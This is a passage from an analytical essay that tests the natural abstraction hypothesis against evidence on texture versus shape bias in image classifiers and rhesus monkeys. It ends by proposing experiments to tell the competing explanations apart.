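Texture bias does not contradict the claim about subsets. People also have concepts of fur, bark and brickwork, so a network that relies on these textures is still using concepts that people have. A better counterexample would be a network that relied on features that people have no concept of and could not easily learn to recognize.

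The findings more strongly challenge the claim that natural abstractions are discrete. Lang, Chan and Jenner contrast a system that tracks a gear's speed and temperature with one that tracks only some weighted sum of them. If any weights would do, there would be a continuum of abstractions rather than a short list. ResNet-50's shape bias rose gradually as Hermann and colleagues added alterations, which looks rather like a change in such weights. However, the network could have had separate features for fur and outline throughout, with only their influence on the final answer changing. We can't tell from a shape-bias score whether the network has one blended feature or two features with adjustable weights.

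The findings give more support to the claim that general systems *can* learn the abstractions, since AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to classify by either texture or shape when only that cue predicted the label. Lang, Chan and Jenner give the example of people who have never seen snow, who lack the concept but would learn it from very few examples. By this standard, a low score on object anagrams doesn't refute universality. A network that needed millions of examples to start using the arrangement of parts would be harder to reconcile with universality.

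The evidence counts most against the claim that people and models both use these abstractions. An ordinary ResNet-50 does far worse than people on object anagrams. Networks can also differ from one another after the same training, as AlexNet and VGG-16 do in shape bias.

This one case is not enough to judge universality. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence for it. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, neural networks appear to contain representations of concepts that people can recognise, and engineers have merged separately trained models with some success. As evidence against universality, Lang, Chan and Jenner cite a study in which different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In another, small networks learned different representations of the same mathematical problem even with the same design and the same order of training examples.

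In both the BERT and cue-conflict results, learners agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones. One would expect this if training leaves open several solutions that work equally well on the training distribution.

### Monkeys and the cue-conflict images

Monkeys, like people, see a moving, three-dimensional world, so if still photographs were the whole cause of texture bias, monkeys should respond to cue-conflict images much as people do. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two rhesus macaques to choose between pairs of objects from ten categories, using photographs from the Microsoft COCO collection. They then tested the monkeys on images from Geirhos and colleagues.

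When shape and texture matched, the monkeys' accuracy ranged from 80% to 89% across shapes. When they conflicted, accuracy varied widely with the combination. For elephant shapes with chair textures it fell to 14%, well below the 50% that guessing would give in a choice between two objects. The texture must therefore have pulled the monkeys towards the wrong answer, not just made the shape harder to see. Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area essential for recognising objects, partly matched the monkeys' pattern of confusions, with a consistency of 0.36.

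Zaidi and Kar conclude that monkeys' reliance on shape depends on the context and is less robust than people's. This is some evidence against the idea that living in a three-dimensional world is enough to produce a human-like shape bias. But the study tested only two monkeys, and the human results come from earlier experiments with a different task. The monkeys had also trained on photographs in which they could use either shape or texture to earn the reward, which may have taught them to use texture.

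The result for the worst combination is suspect, because the chair textures were probably pictures of several chairs. A monkey that responded to "chair texture" may have recognised the shape of a chair, or part of one. If so, the 14% is due more to the test pictures than to monkeys' preference for surfaces.

### Which pictures count as the world?

A defender of the hypothesis can also reply that classifiers trained with different augmentations are learning from different environments. The hypothesis already allows abstractions to depend on the learner's data, as in the snow example.

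Differences in training data explain many of the findings, but not the gap between AlexNet and VGG-16 or the effect of the learning rate on shape match. Attributing the learning rate's effect to the data would require counting the learning rate as part of the network's "world", which is a strained use of the word.

The findings do not settle which distribution of images the hypothesis is about. ImageNet consists of photographs that people chose to take and upload, usually with the object in view and in decent light. People never see the world as random crops enlarged to full size. They do see a blurred and colourless view in infancy, and training that starts with an imitation of it produces a strong shape bias, but they see that way for only one stage of their lives.

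*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* suggests a way to avoid having to choose one distribution as the real one. Its theorem concerns a mixture of several distributions over the same variables. If a latent is approximately natural over the mixture, and stays so when the weights of the distributions change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. One could therefore look for latents that stay approximately natural however the distributions are weighted.

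In the toy model, one could mix pictures whose texture and shape always match with pictures whose texture and shape are independent. Texture alone is natural for the matching pictures but fails mediation for the others, so it can't remain natural however the two kinds are weighted. Texture and shape together can, provided that they only have to be recoverable from all the patches but one. By this criterion, adding repainted photographs to the training set reveals that texture and shape are separate, which the matching photographs had hidden, but doesn't show that texture was a false abstraction.

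This answer is attractive, but someone still has to decide which distributions go into the mixture. Textures could be reliable in a world where outlines were not, and aerial photographs of farmland may come close to this.

Another weakness of the guarantee of translation is that it assumes both agents make exactly the same predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests that the guarantee may not hold when the predictions are only approximately the same. This matters for any comparison between a child and a classifier, because their predictions agree approximately at best.

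Classifiers do not fit the theorem's setting very well. Wentworth and Lorell's agents model the joint distribution of all the observables, and their latents must explain everything that the observables share. A classifier only has to predict the label. If a little fur is enough for that, the theorem does not require the classifier to represent the outline too. The theorem might apply more directly to models that learn to generate pictures, since these have to get both the outline and the fur right.

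Wentworth and Lorell offer informal reasons to expect a wider range of systems to use natural latents. One is that a system that must reason robustly from whatever input it gets will tend to track information available in all its inputs. But for a classifier that gets one crop at a time, that information is more likely to be texture than global shape. Given this argument for convergence, we would have expected standard ImageNet training to produce at least some of the texture bias.

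### Shape that a network encodes but does not use

The remaining defence is that texture-biased and shape-biased networks have both learned both abstractions, texture and shape, and differ only in which one determines their answer. As this account predicts, Hermann and colleagues could decode shape quite well from the layers of a texture-biased network. *The representation of object drawings and sketches* reports a related result from comparing a convolutional network's responses to photographs, drawings and sketches of the same objects. In the middle layers, the pattern of similarities between objects was much the same for all three kinds of picture. In later layers the patterns no longer matched, and the network classified drawings and sketches poorly, partly because of its texture bias.

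A network with this structure could have much in common with people up to its last few layers. The middle layers are evidence for universality if it is a claim about what a system represents, but much weaker evidence if it is a claim about the concepts a system uses to tell cats from elephants.

Decodability is a weak test, though. The photograph contains all the information about the cat's outline, so a good enough decoder could recover the outline from the raw pixels, but that wouldn't show that the pixels contain the concept of a cat. Decoding shows that a network has learned something only if it works better on the trained network than on the pixels or on an untrained network.

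Lang, Chan and Jenner raise the same difficulty about the theory as a whole. The natural latent conditions concern what information a variable contains, not how easy it is to extract. Their example is a one-way function, which scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The output contains all the information in the input, but no one can use it. Two agents could therefore have latents that are equivalent by the formal definition and still be unable to understand each other. For the hypothesis to make alignment easier, translating between their latents must be feasible in practice.

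A linear classifier is a reasonable safeguard against crediting the network with work the classifier did, because it can do little processing of its own. A stronger test is whether the network can use the shape information. Mummadi and colleagues came close to this when they roughly doubled how often an ordinary network answered by shape, just by rescaling its filters.

So the defence seems fairly convincing for the sort of shape that cue-conflict images measure, much of which is probably local, but less convincing for configural shape. In the tests by Doshi and colleagues, the responses of every layer of ResNet-50 depended more on which patches a picture contained than on which animal it showed. It might still be possible to decode the arrangement of the patches from ResNet-50, but nothing suggests that the network already represents it and needs only a small adjustment to use it.

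### Results that would separate the explanations

One useful experiment would be to train AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on the same predetermined mixture of ordinary and repainted photographs, with the same augmentation and several random starting weights each. Researchers would then add more kinds of variation and check whether the networks' reliance on texture, local shape and configural shape became more alike. If it did, the earlier differences were probably due to narrow data. If AlexNet and VGG-16 still differed as much as they do now, even on varied pictures, the data would be an unlikely explanation, and the case against universality would be much stronger.

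Another experiment could test translation directly by fitting a linear map from the responses of a texture-biased ResNet-50 to those of a shape-biased one, using only ordinary photographs. Researchers would then try the map on cue-conflict images and object anagrams. If it still predicted the second network's responses, the networks would have the same abstractions in a similar form and differ only in their decisions. If it worked on photographs but failed on the other images, the abstractions would match only where the cues occur together, as in the toy model with matching textures and shapes. Two networks with the same training but different starting weights would provide the baseline, since even their responses won't match perfectly.

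The snow example suggests a third test, which measures how fast a network learns. Researchers would take a network with a low anagram score, freeze every layer except the last, and train it on a few anagrams of some animals. The network would then classify anagrams of the same animals made from new patches. If it learned to do this quickly, that would mean it already represented something close to configural shape, and standard training had only failed to make it use that representation. If it needed thousands of examples, or failed until its earlier layers were also trained, then standard training had not produced that abstraction, although the photographs contained everything needed to learn it.
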